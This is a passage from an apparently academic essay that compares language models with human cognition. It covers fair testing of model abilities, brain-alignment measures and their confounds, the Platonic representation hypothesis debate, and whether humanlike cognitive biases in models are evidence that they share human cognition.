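| Solver | Original puzzle | Gap moved | Symbols instead of digits |
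| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models beat people on the original puzzles but fell far behind when the gap moved, although the patterns were the same. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions, so it probably understood the format. The drop may have occurred because training a model to continue text makes it better at supplying a missing item at the end. If so, these models had learned to complete patterns in one direction, not to reason about the whole grid. They had to answer without a chain of thought, so they might have solved the puzzles with more computation.

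### Two objections to making allowances

A defender of a model can always propose a more generous test. If the model fails when it answers directly, perhaps it needs to reason first, and if it still fails, perhaps it needs examples, a tool or a different prompt. If every such proposal had to be accepted, no result could show that a model lacked an ability. Firestone accepts that some other test might reveal an ability to judge sameness in the networks that failed, just as Nim might have learned language under more favourable conditions. But each time a model fails a more generous test, fewer explanations remain other than a missing ability. In practice, fair testing has removed some differences and confirmed others.

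Help can also replace the ability being tested. A person who can't multiply can get the right answer with a calculator, but this doesn't reveal a hidden ability to multiply. GPT-4's use of code is less of a concern, because the code only found the positions of letters and the model still had to work out the rule. If the code had solved the whole analogy, the result wouldn't have shown whether GPT-4 could solve it without code.

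The other objection is that a human limit may be part of the cognition being compared. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and superhuman memory, and propose building models with more humanlike memory. On this view, limited memory is one of the reasons people read as they do, rather than a nuisance that hides how they really read.

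Firestone's first rule therefore has a drawback. If researchers add a human limit to a model and it starts to behave like a person, they have learned that the limit explains the difference, but not that the original model, which millions of people use without that limit, processes language as people do.

Retraining a system raises a similar problem. Many image-recognition networks would call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images whose textures were useless for naming objects, and those networks learned to go by shape. Firestone takes this as a sign that networks could have used shape all along but had no need to. The result shows that networks of this kind can learn to rely on shape, but not that the original networks could already do so.

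### When a failure counts as auxiliary

Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary factor to lower performance and to be conceptually independent of the ability tested. With some safeguards against endless excuses, this becomes a usable test. A failure counts as auxiliary if it meets four conditions:

1. Researchers can define the ability without mentioning the factor. Knowing that "every child have studied" is ungrammatical doesn't require choosing between "1" and "2", so the format of Hu and Frank's question qualifies.
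2. Removing the factor restores performance on new problems while everything else stays the same.
3. The help doesn't supply the ability itself. A system that lacks the ability should still fail when it receives the same help.
4. Researchers name the factor in advance, and count the failure against the system if removing the factor makes no difference.

The nested-sentence result mostly passes this test. Instructions are separate from grammar, and a few examples brought models up to the human level. To check the third condition, researchers could write examples that follow an invented agreement rule. If two examples also taught the model that rule, its success with English would be weaker evidence that it already knew the English rule.

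The letter analogies meet the first condition but not yet the second, because GPT-4 was given code and a chain of thought at the same time. The reversal curse shows that whether a failure counts as auxiliary depends on which ability researchers say they are testing. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so their failure is auxiliary if the ability is drawing the inference, but not if the ability is using facts learned in training.

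Evidence from inside a model can settle cases that its behaviour leaves open. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure comes from the parts of the model that normally produce success or from other parts that interfere with them. In the networks trained on clock arithmetic, researchers could identify the general method and the memorised answers separately, so they didn't have to guess that the networks had a hidden ability.

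### Competence without a shared method

Even when a fair test removes a difference in scores, the model may not solve the task as people do. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that writing code to find a letter's position is not a humanlike solution.

Melanie Mitchell gives another example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture. Her group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, visual puzzles that required working out how one coloured grid turns into another. When they produced the right grid, people also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini based its rule on the numbers that stood for the colours.

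That comparison wasn't fully fair either, since people saw colours and the models received numbers. When the models received images instead, they did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Scores alone overestimated the models' grasp of the rules with numbers and underestimated it with images.

Differences can remain even when models' judgments closely track people's. Lappin describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. Without context, three models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89. Earlier research had found that people give less extreme ratings when they read another text first, rating bad sentences higher and good ones lower. In the new experiment, an image shown before the sentence had this effect on models but almost no such effect on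 people. Lappin attributes the difference to people being able to ignore an irrelevant picture more easily than an irrelevant text, while a model treats both as part of the context.

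## Similar internal representations, different failures

Two systems can give the same answer by different methods, so researchers also compare what happens inside people and models. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an internal state or representation, which the model uses to compute its answer. In several studies, the internal states of language models resembled human brain activity and similarity judgments surprisingly closely. This resemblance needs explaining if a misspelled word can change the opinions the same models express.

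### How to compare a model with a brain

In a typical experiment, people read or hear sentences while a scanner records activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The model receives the same sentences. Researchers use most of the sentences to find weights that turn the model's numbers into a voxel's response:

$$\hat y_i = b + w_1h_{i1} + w_2h_{i2} + \dots + w_mh_{im}$$

Here $h_{i1}$ to $h_{im}$ are the model's numbers for sentence $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted response of one voxel. The researchers then keep the weights fixed, predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation $r$ between the predictions and the recordings. This method is called linear prediction.

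Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise allows, and divide by it:

$$\text{brain score}=\frac{r(\hat y,\,y)}{\text{ceiling}}$$

In *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the ceiling for one set of brain scans was 0.32. A model with a correlation of 0.16 would score 50%, and one with a correlation of 0.32 would score 100%, although a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

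Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of inputs in system A, do the same in system B, and check whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order:

$$\text{RSA}=\text{rank correlation of } D_A(i,j) \text{ and } D_B(i,j) \text{ over all pairs}$$

If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "lorry" in both systems, the score goes up. The distances can come from a model's internal states, from brain recordings or from people's ratings of how similar two things are.

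### Two systems that match until the inputs change

Both methods can miss a large difference between two systems if the inputs barely vary in the feature that the systems treat differently. Suppose two systems read four opinion statements, represent each as a single number, and agree with a statement if its number is above 6. In system A, the number depends only on the statement's meaning. System B adds 10 times the share of misspelled words to that number. In the ordinary text, statements 1 and 2 have no misspellings, and 5% of the words in statements 3 and 4 are misspelled. In the altered text, every word in statements 1 and 2 is misspelled, and statements 3 and 4 have no misspellings.

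| Statement | System A, either text | System B, ordinary text | System B, altered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |

On the ordinary text, the two systems' numbers have a correlation above 0.99. Their RSA score is exactly 1 because they rank the six distances between statements in the same order. Both systems agree only with statement 4. On the altered text, the RSA score falls to −0.37, and a line fitted to the ordinary text predicts system B's numbers with a correlation of −0.40. System B now agrees with statements 1, 2 and 4, while system A still agrees only with statement 4.

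The same can happen with images. Simulations in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* produced high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways, because the image sets contained confounds. For example, if every animal in a set of photographs is furry and every vehicle is shiny, a system that classifies by texture and one that classifies by shape will both put the animals close together and far from the vehicles.

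### Predicting brain activity from language models

Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict three sets of brain recordings. In two of them, people in a scanner read short passages or listened to stories about five minutes long. In the third, people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read single sentences. GPT2-XL, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT, explained close to 100% of what was predictable in the recordings for the passages and the sentences, and 32% for the stories. Earlier generations of models had typically explained at most 30 to 50%.

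Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. No other language task showed this relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. Yet even untrained models scored well above chance.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found simpler explanations for much of this success. One problem was that earlier studies had chosen test sentences at random, so these often came from the same passages as the sentences used for fitting. Scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading, so a predictor could do well just by identifying which passage a sentence came from.

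Feghhi and colleagues tested how much this mattered with a predictor that contained no information about language, only about which scans were close together in time. With the random division, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did on the passages. When they instead kept each passage whole, GPT2-XL's middle layers went from the worst at predicting brain activity to the best.

They then kept the passages whole and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simple features could account for:

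$$\text{share accounted for}=1-\frac{R^2_{\text{features and model}}-R^2_{\text{features}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in new recordings that a predictor explains, so the numerator is the share that the language model explains beyond the simple features. The table shows the results for the two passage experiments, which had nine and six participants. Each row adds a feature to those above it.

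| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| A fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| The sense of each word, such as "mouse" the animal or the device | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence length and position accounted for at least 98% of the untrained model's success. The numbers an untrained network produces for each token tend to have a positive average, so when Feghhi and colleagues added them up over a sentence, longer sentences had larger totals. On the single sentences, word position accounted for about 82% of the trained model's success, and on the stories GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

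The fixed list of numbers for a word contains a good deal about its meaning, so models and brains may well represent word meanings in related ways. But the results remove most of the evidence in these recordings that models and brains combine words into sentences in related ways. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that recordings with more data from each person might still reveal such a similarity.

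*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* extended the analysis to more models and methods. A public review of that study in *Open reviews* (2025) agrees with its criticism of dividing the data randomly but traces the affected results to "a particular thread of papers", so the criticism doesn't apply to every brain comparison.

### Newer brain comparisons

Later studies suggest that the match between models and brains is real but leave its cause open. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match held under new similarity measures and after dimensionality reduction, and that it depended on training the models on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found the match in people listening to stories in Mandarin,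 English and French. But the layers that best predicted brain activity were not the ones expected under a theory based on prediction, which weakens the argument that models match brains because both predict the next word.

Antonello and Huth offer another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). Learning to predict words may lead a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and these features may fit brain data whether or not the brain predicts anything.

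*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim for a shared process. It compares 17 models with brain recordings from people listening to 10 hours of an audiobook, using both the timing and strength of each brain response. A similar order of steps would be better evidence of a shared process than a match that ignores time, though any system that works from sounds or letters up to meanings would go through some of the same stages.

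Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity poorly while staying good at predicting text. These models did worse in tests on more than 200 language tasks, so the information that predicts brain activity is also useful to the model. We would expect this if models and people share a process, but also if both simply need to know what words mean.

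The most sceptical study, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), required a model to pass four tests. The model had to predict brain activity better than control features did, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain recordings, lose accuracy in a specific way when Jia removed one kind of information, and come close to the noise ceiling. The control features included random numbers and the model's own numbers shifted in time. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed any of the tests, although one run of brain recordings could pass the similarity test against another.

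This result is better evidence that a positive score can have a trivial cause than that no model resembles a brain. Only 35 of Jia's 414 prediction scores were above zero even before the comparison with controls, so these models barely predicted these recordings. Some tests also had few independent recordings.

Research on vision supports testing patterns as well as single scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) compares how brain regions resemble one another with how a model resembles each region. Models that looked equivalent when matched with one region at a time differed sharply on this test. The paper concludes that an ordinary score may be enough for using a model to predict brain activity, but not for claiming that the model computes what the brain does.

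### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world. This applies the independent arrival hypothesis to representations, and it resembles Cannell's claim that models and brains converge.

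To compare networks that read text with networks that process images, Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model, and for its caption the nearest neighbours in a language model. They then measured how much the two sets overlapped:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

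The comparison used $n=1{,}024$ pairs, and each set $N$ contained $k=10$ neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Huh and colleagues argue that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so capable networks end up with similar ones. They acknowledge that this similarity is limited where two senses may carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

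The overlap was small in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured 0.135 for one pair of models, so the two sets had between one and two of their ten neighbours in common on average. Chance would give about a tenth of a neighbour. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.008.

With so few images, two models may match an image with the same neighbour only because nothing is closer. If the set contains only one photograph of a car, both models will match it with whatever else is most like a car. Given millions of images, a vision model may match it with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches it with a caption that names the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so having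 more images doesn't by itself explain the collapse.

When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of all the images, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. The models therefore seem to form similar broad categories but differ in which items are most similar within them. More detailed captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. The trend also appears to be levelling off, because recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests did not match vision models more closely, although the original trend predicted that they would.

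### What the disputed measures can detect

Measures of overall similarity are also disputed. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two complete tables of similarities between inputs and gives identical tables a score of 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations can score well above zero when they have many dimensions and the sample is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

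Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and finding the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the large model now looks less similar than the small one. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near each other but not on overall structure, and named this view after Plato's student Aristotle.

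*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied by distinguishing the relations between inputs from the distances between them. The researchers joined all the inputs into one network using the shortest possible set of links, and found that more capable models increasingly shared these links too. The agreement weakened when the links also had to be similar in length.

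The newest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on both conclusions. About 88% of the links that models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues had mostly measured neighbour overlap again. The correction used by Gröger and colleagues can also remove too much when applied to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a size trend of 0.68 into −0.85, though that family had only three sizes, which is too few to establish a trend in either direction. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

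The result can depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme values before their comparison. In another family of models, Shi and colleagues found trends with model size of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with trimming, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

A more basic objection is that similar patterns may represent different things. If a state occurs both when an animal sees a fly and when it sees a small black pellet, the state could represent flies or small dark things. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between representations can't settle what they represent, and recommends studying what a system uses a representation to do. These experiments also compared networks with one another, so even full convergence between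 them would not show that people represent the world in the same way.

### Concepts that match in outline

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared concepts in language models and people. The models inferred concepts from information in their prompts, and their representations of a concept settled into a similar structure across contexts. This structure predicted both human judgments and patterns of brain activity, even though the models had never seen or touched the things they represented.

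Language models match people more closely on some aspects of concepts than on others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on aspects such as emotion, but less close on how things look, sound or feel and on the movements people make with them. GPT-4 was closer than GPT-3.5, and this improvement was associated with having learned from images. These are old models, but the result suggests that some differences come from a lack of information rather than a different way of organising it.

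Other differences may remain even when the information is available. Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, describe a trade-off between storing less and keeping useful meaning. For example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". The researchers found that models group words into broad categories much as people do but differ from people in the finer distinctions. They caution that their measures capture only part of what human concepts do.

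### How similar states can lead to different errors

At least four explanations could reconcile these similarities with the errors that people don't make. They can all be right, for different biases.

Models may share only the coarse structure of human concepts. If so, two answers that a person can easily tell apart may have almost the same internal representation in a model, which would then give them similar probabilities. Letter preferences affect the choice most when those probabilities are close. Researchers could test this explanation with pairs of answers that people rate as equally different, including some pairs that are close together in the model's internal states and some that are far apart. If the explanation is right, changing the letters should change the model's choice much more often for the close pairs. This would explain when a letter affects the choice, but not why the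 model favours A.

A model could also represent a question much as a person does but turn that representation into an answer differently. There is already some evidence for this. The models in Huang's study kept a fairly steady moral stance in ratings and free text while their yes–no answers changed with the wording, and models in *CogBattery* had useful information about their own accuracy that they failed to express in words. To test this directly, researchers could train a simple classifier to read a model's judgment from its internal state on ordinary questions, then apply it to reworded ones. If the classifier's output stays the same while the model's answer changes, the problem arises after the judgment has formed. Researchers could confirm this by replacing only the state just before the answer, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "Texas" for "California".

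Errors caused by typos may start much earlier, in the input coding, because a misspelling changes how the tokenizer splits a word. To test this, researchers could give a model a misspelled question but replace its states in the first few layers with those from the correctly spelled version. If the error comes only from input coding, the answer should return to normal, and so should the match with human similarity ratings in the later layers. A difference in read-out would remain, because it doesn't depend on how the input was coded.

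The remaining explanation is that the representations were never as similar as the scores suggested. The passages and stories used in brain studies contain few misspelled words and no pairs of questions that differ only in whether "yes" or "no" means acting. In this respect they resemble the ordinary text in the example of systems A and B. They also don't test whether a model can use a fact in both directions, so researchers could fail to notice that it stores a fact and its reverse separately.

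To check for weak measures of similarity, researchers could add altered versions of each question and ask people to rate how similar they are in meaning. People would presumably rate a question and its misspelled copy as close. If a model placed them as far apart as two unrelated questions, even in the layers from which it produces its answer, its high score on ordinary text would have been misleading. The test should also include changes that leave the question's tokens intact, such as new answer labels, because a low score on misspelled text alone could come from how the model encodes its input. If the model kept all the versions close together but still changed its answer, the similarity would be real, and the failure would more likely come from how the model turns its representations into an answer.

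## Weighing humanlike and non-human biases together

Comparisons of internal states have not settled whether models think as people do, so much of the case still rests on behaviour. The usual argument from shared biases goes like this:

1. Language models show many of the biases that people show.
2. They are more likely to show these biases if they share human cognition than if they don't.
3. So they probably share human cognition.

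The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. If shared cognition makes a humanlike bias only slightly more likely, finding that bias is only slight evidence for shared cognition, and errors that people don't make may be stronger evidence against it.

### Whether models show human biases

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest support for the first premise in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They gave 20 models 30,000 tests of 30 biases, all involving management decisions such as how to divide a budget. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the framing effect averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39, both in the human direction. Only two biases went strongly in the opposite direction. People tend to keep things as they are and hold on to losing investments, while the models preferred change in both cases.

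In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 items from the same benchmark. The items covered six biases, and only anchoring ran in the human direction. The framing effect was reliably reversed, and three other biases leaned toward reversal. If this is right, the first premise is much weaker for these models.

But the reversals may come from the scoring. Both studies multiply the difference between two answers by a parameter that marks the expected direction. Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the answer to the biased version from the answer to the neutral one, while Kraishan's subtracts them in the opposite order. Kraishan intends positive scores to mean a humanlike shift, but if the parameter came from the benchmark unchanged, many humanlike shifts would get negative scores. Each bias also had only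 five items. The size of the shifts doesn't depend on their sign, so Kraishan's results are still good evidence that irrelevant details change these models' answers.

### What one bias is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence $E$ on the odds between two hypotheses, here shared cognition ($S$) and text imitation ($T$):

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(T\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid T)}$$

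The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how strongly each hypothesis led us to expect the evidence.

The table gives an example with one humanlike bias, the framing effect, and one non-human bias, opinions that change when a question is misspelled. All the likelihoods are invented. The example also assumes that exactly one of the three hypotheses is true, although different biases in a real model could have different causes.

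| | Shared cognition | Text imitation | Independent arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the framing effect | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that spelling changes opinions | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after finding the framing effect | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Probability after finding both | 20% | 45% | 34% |

The framing effect multiplies the odds of shared cognition against imitation by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so even odds become 1.125 to 1. The spelling effect then multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which lowers them to 0.45 to 1.

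The framing effect is weak evidence of shared cognition because textbooks describe it and ordinary writers show it, so a good imitator of human text would probably show it too. If imitation alone gives a model an 80% chance of showing the effect, then observing it favors shared cognition by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, even if shared cognition would make the effect certain.

The absence of a humanlike bias can be stronger evidence than its presence. On the same numbers, the chance of finding no framing effect is 10% under shared cognition and 20% under imitation, so finding none would halve the odds of shared cognition relative to imitation. It therefore matters whether Kraishan's reversals are real.

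The result depends heavily on the figure for spelling. Someone who thinks models share human cognition but receive text through a fragile tokenizer might put the chance of a spelling effect at 45% instead of 20%. The odds after both findings would then be almost exactly even. The disagreement is about whether such errors are errors of judgment or only errors in how the model takes in text, and counting more biases won't resolve it.

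### Why ten biases are not ten pieces of evidence

A defender of shared cognition could reply that there are dozens of humanlike biases. Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise a probability of 50% to about 76%.

We can multiply the likelihood ratios for separate biases only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose a model has read thousands of descriptions of psychology experiments and answers similar questions the way the participants did. Once we have found the framing effect in this model, we should expect anchoring and loss aversion too. If shared cognition makes them equally likely at that point, each has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and all ten biases together provide little more evidence than the first.

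Results from different models aren't independent either. Itzhak and colleagues scored each model on 32 biases and measured how clearly the resulting profiles fell into groups, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so the profiles overlapped a good deal, but models with the same pretraining tended to have similar biases. Many developers also train on overlapping collections of text, so finding a bias in 20 models is much weaker evidence than 20 independent discoveries.

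The choice of tests skews the record further. Malberg and colleagues started from a list of 188 human biases, ranked them by how many management publications mentioned them, and took the top 30, with a few replacements. This was sensible for a study of business decisions, but it favours the biases a model would be most expected to learn by imitating text. They also reversed the order of the answer options in half the tests to cancel out models' known preference for certain positions, so that bias could not appear in the results.

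Neither tests for human biases nor collections of strange failures, such as miscounted letters, show what share of a model's errors is humanlike. If a model had 30 human biases and 70 that no person has, tests for the 30 human ones would find them all and make the model look thoroughly human. A collection of strange failures would instead be skewed toward the non-human ones.

Wrong answers that don't fit the bias under test are also worth examining. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes an earlier study that gave GPT-3.5 problems designed to reveal human biases. Many of the model's wrong answers had nothing to do with those biases. Some were calculation mistakes, and in others it reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

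### Content effects in reasoning

Better evidence comes from studies that compare people and models in more detail. People often call this argument valid: all students read; some people who read also write essays; therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays", although both versions are invalid for the same reason. Psychologists call this a content effect, because an argument's subject matter affects how well people judge its logic.

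In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new reasoning problems that the models could not have seen in training and gave them to both models and people. The models included GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, and both paid more attention to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable.

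Even among problems of the same type, those that people found hard tended to be hard for models too. Models were also less confident, as measured by log-probability, on arguments that people took longer to judge. Merely learning that people have a "belief bias" would not obviously lead a model to match them this closely on individual problems.

The Wason selection task gave a more mixed result. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose 3 instead of 7. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

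Models also did better with realistic rules, but the large ones were generally more accurate than people and made different mistakes. People more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose an irrelevant card such as F. This difference is uncertain, because another way of scoring the models made their errors more like people's in some cases.

Test format also affected an easier task. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, an earlier version of the study, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues had the model Chinchilla complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Chinchilla did much better when the logical answer was also true in reality. In the later version, models saw both possible answers and chose between them. They were highly accurate, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy.

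Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the bad inferences in human text (the text imitation hypothesis), or that people and models may both learn to rely on familiar content because it usually leads to the right answer (the independent arrival hypothesis). They don't conclude that models reason as people do, and their experiments fit both hypotheses.

### Where humanlike biases come from

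If humanlike biases came only from post-training, they would be weak evidence about what models learn from human text. Itzhak and colleagues traced the biases mainly to pretraining, but their scores before and after fine-tuning are less clear-cut. The table covers the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias on valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
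| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the bias appeared during fine-tuning, and the base models showed almost none. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models kept their negative scores on the first two biases and most T5 models kept their positive ones. The researchers infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

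The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes models' biases partly to human errors in pretraining text and partly to later training on ratings from people who are themselves biased. However, Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in content effects between base models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

OLMo's belief bias score of −0.32 is hard to reconcile with either shared cognition or absorption from human text, since both predict a bias in the human direction. The result is weak evidence because OLMo is a small model and the scores varied between training runs, but it does show that pretraining on human text need not produce a human bias.

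### Similar biases that differ in form or size

A humanlike score can also hide a different pattern. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with earlier results from people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each trial presented a simplified criminal case with one block of evidence for guilt and another for innocence. Participants and models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 at the end, and in half the conditions they also gave a rating after the first block.

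Neither the order of the evidence nor the early rating should affect the final rating. The table shows how much each changed the final rating, in points on the ten-point scale, calculated from the published averages.

| | Evidence of guilt comes last | Early rating added, evidence of guilt first | Early rating added, evidence of guilt last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +1.3 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
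| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher guilt ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. In people, giving an early rating pushed the final rating further toward the latest evidence, raising it when the evidence of guilt came last and lowering it when that evidence came first. In GPT-4o, an early rating raised the final one in both orders. A study that had tested only cases where the evidence of guilt came last would have found the same bias in people and GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern, but its effects were smaller.

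The order effect may have different causes in people and models. One explanation for jurors is that they remember recent evidence better, but a model still has the whole case in its prompt. The people also read the cases in Polish and the models read them in English, though it is hard to see why translation would make an early rating raise judgments of guilt in both orders.

The bias in judging character from faces differs between models and people mainly in size, as does the omission bias in moral advice. People judge strangers as competent or trustworthy from their facial features, with little or no basis in fact. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more or less competent. GPT-4o gave the answer expected from human ratings 87.8% of the time, and GPT-5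 did so 94.3% of the time. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would do so about 62.7% of the time.

The gap is probably exaggerated. The human figure is estimated from ratings of single faces, not measured with the same test. It also pools many people who disagree with one another, while the model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly. A single person questioned 600 times might be much more consistent than a crowd. Researchers could test this by comparing the model with individuals who each judge every pair several times.

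In another experiment, they showed GPT-4o photographs of rhesus monkeys that people had rated as nice or mean. It chose the nicer-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. The model had almost certainly never seen these monkeys described as nice or mean, so the result is evidence that it wasn't repeating a judgment it had read. It could still have been imitating people in a broader sense, by learning from human text and images which features people associate with a kind face and applying that association to another species.

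### Whether behaviour is evidence at all

Some researchers use the word "bias" without claiming any shared process. The benchmark *CogBias* (2026) applies the term to behaviour that resembles human biases, and attributes that behaviour to statistical correlations in training data, which it considers fundamentally different from human heuristics. But those correlations explain where a bias came from, not how the model produces it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) has a stronger objection to Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. It argues that such a system could learn to predict almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not a mind produced them, so its success with human data is close to what we would expect on any hypothesis.

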